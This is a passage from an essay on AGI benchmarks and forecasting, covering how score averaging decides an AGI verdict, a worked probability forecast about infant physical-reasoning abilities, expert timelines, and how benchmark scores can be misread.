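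Astra recorded the games in its own terse notation, which listed where things were and which way the player was facing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Claude Opus 5 similarly turning the tasks into algebra. A game on a grid is easy to write down this way, unlike a photograph of a crowded bookshelf. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

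### How the averaging decides the verdict

Even a scheme that tests the infant abilities well can lead to opposite conclusions depending on how it combines the scores. Suppose a system scores 95 on nine components and lower on the tenth, which covers the infant abilities. The table compares the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores), and the minimum.

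| Score on the tenth component | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 93.5 | 93.4 | 80 |
| 50 | 90.5 | 89.1 | 50 |
| 20 | 87.5 | 81.3 | 20 |
| 0 | 85.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the pass mark is 90 and the tenth score is 50, the same system counts as general under the arithmetic mean, narrowly misses under the geometric mean, and fails badly under the minimum.

Which average to use depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, in which case the arithmetic mean is suitable, or every component is required, in which case the minimum is. People sometimes suggest the geometric mean as a compromise because it penalises uneven scores, but here it hardly penalises a score of 50 and becomes severe only when a score is close to zero.

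A practical disadvantage of the minimum is that one bad test can decide the result. Suppose a system has all ten abilities, but each test has an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing the system, perhaps because a picture was too small to read. The system will then fail at least one test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Treating the infant abilities as a threshold therefore requires a much better test of them than counting them as a tenth of an average.

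### A worked forecast

Disagreement about whether the infant abilities are necessary affects forecasts less than one might expect. Suppose, for illustration, that all the other abilities have a 0.7 probability of reaching the required level by 2030, and that if they do, the infant abilities have a 0.6 probability of having arrived by then.

If general intelligence does not require the infant abilities, the probability of AGI by 2030 is 0.7. If it does, the probability is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Someone whose credence in necessity is *c* should average the two:

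P(AGI by 2030) = 0.7(1 − *c*) + 0.42*c* = 0.7 − 0.28*c*

Someone with 30% credence that the abilities are necessary would forecast 62%, and someone with 80% credence would forecast 48%. Their credences differ by 50 percentage points, but their forecasts differ by only 14.

The 0.28 is the probability that everything except the infant abilities arrives in time and they don't, which is the only case where it matters whether they are necessary. If the infant abilities are improving quickly, their chance of arriving in time might be 0.9 instead of 0.6. The 0.28 then falls to 0.07, and the two forecasts become 0.68 and 0.64. If they are improving slowly and the chance is 0.2, the forecasts are 0.53 and 0.25. A forecaster may therefore learn more from the rate of improvement on infant tests than from the argument about necessity. The recent rise in visual scores suggests fast improvement, although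 those tests were for adults.

The two forecasters may expect the same machines. Both could accept a 42% chance that all the abilities arrive by 2030, a 28% chance that all except the infant abilities do, and a 30% chance that the other abilities are not ready by then. If they disagree only about the meaning of "general intelligence", their forecasts differ only in whether the systems in the 28% case count as AGI. Publishing all three probabilities would give readers more information than a single probability of AGI.

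The calculation does not work for the causal claim. If other abilities can't develop without the infant ones, a system that has all the others must have had the infant ones too, and the 28% case can arise only if it lost them. Doubt about the infant abilities then belongs in the 0.7, because slow progress on them would hold back the others.

### What the forecasters assume

LeCun's statements in late 2026 are more about methods than dates. He still maintains that training on text alone will not be enough to reach human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In Seoul in October, he predicted that the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand, predict and act in the physical world, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*.

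In terms of the worked forecast, LeCun gives language models a low chance of acquiring the missing abilities and treats those abilities as essential. He could still expect human-level AI fairly soon if world models progressed quickly. His standard includes chores that a ten-year-old does without training, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). That is more demanding than an infant test, because a robot could know everything an infant knows about plates and still drop them.

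Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The human cognitive abilities in his definition of AGI presumably include knowing how objects behave. If so, Hassabis agrees with LeCun that AGI must have this knowledge, but expects machines to have it sooner.

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. Legg has used the term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. This standard is less demanding in mathematics, since a typical person can't prove new theorems, but not in infant physical reasoning, which a typical person can do. A system must have every ability the standard includes, so if it includes the infant abilities, Legg's estimate implies at least a 65% chance that machines will have them before 2028.

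Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan attach less importance to the date of AGI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will do more to determine how fast AI affects society. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. This differs from the gap between mathematics and everyday physical judgement, because questions such as whether a ball can pass through a shelf also have checkable answers. Models could therefore catch up with infants and still do badly at open-ended work. On this view, learning whether the infant abilities are necessary would do little to change expectations of AI over the next few years.

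### Two ways to misread the scores

A system that fails an infant test can still have large effects. AI research is the clearest example, because most of it is reading, programming and analysing results, which take little physical skill. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

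These figures do not mean that research at OpenAI has become twice as fast, since the agents still failed at more than half of those tasks and people chose which tasks to hand over. But progress in automating research could speed up AI development generally, including work on the infant abilities, even if the systems doing the research do not qualify as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* distinguishes AGI from "Recursive AI", which can carry out all of AI research and development on its own, and notes that Recursive AI could arrive first. A government that waited for a system to pass every part of an AGI test before preparing for automated research might therefore start too late.

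The opposite mistake is to call a system general because it does well on abstract tests, and then trust it with work those tests did not cover. A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that a model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, but weak evidence that it can judge from a photograph whether a stack of boxes will topple. Someone could be injured if a warehouse relied on the model for that judgment.

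Abilities can be uneven even across tasks that require no physical skill. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Someone who knew only the first figure would probably overestimate the second. Burnell and colleagues therefore advise anyone deploying a system to test it on the actual job too, even if it has done well on every cognitive test.
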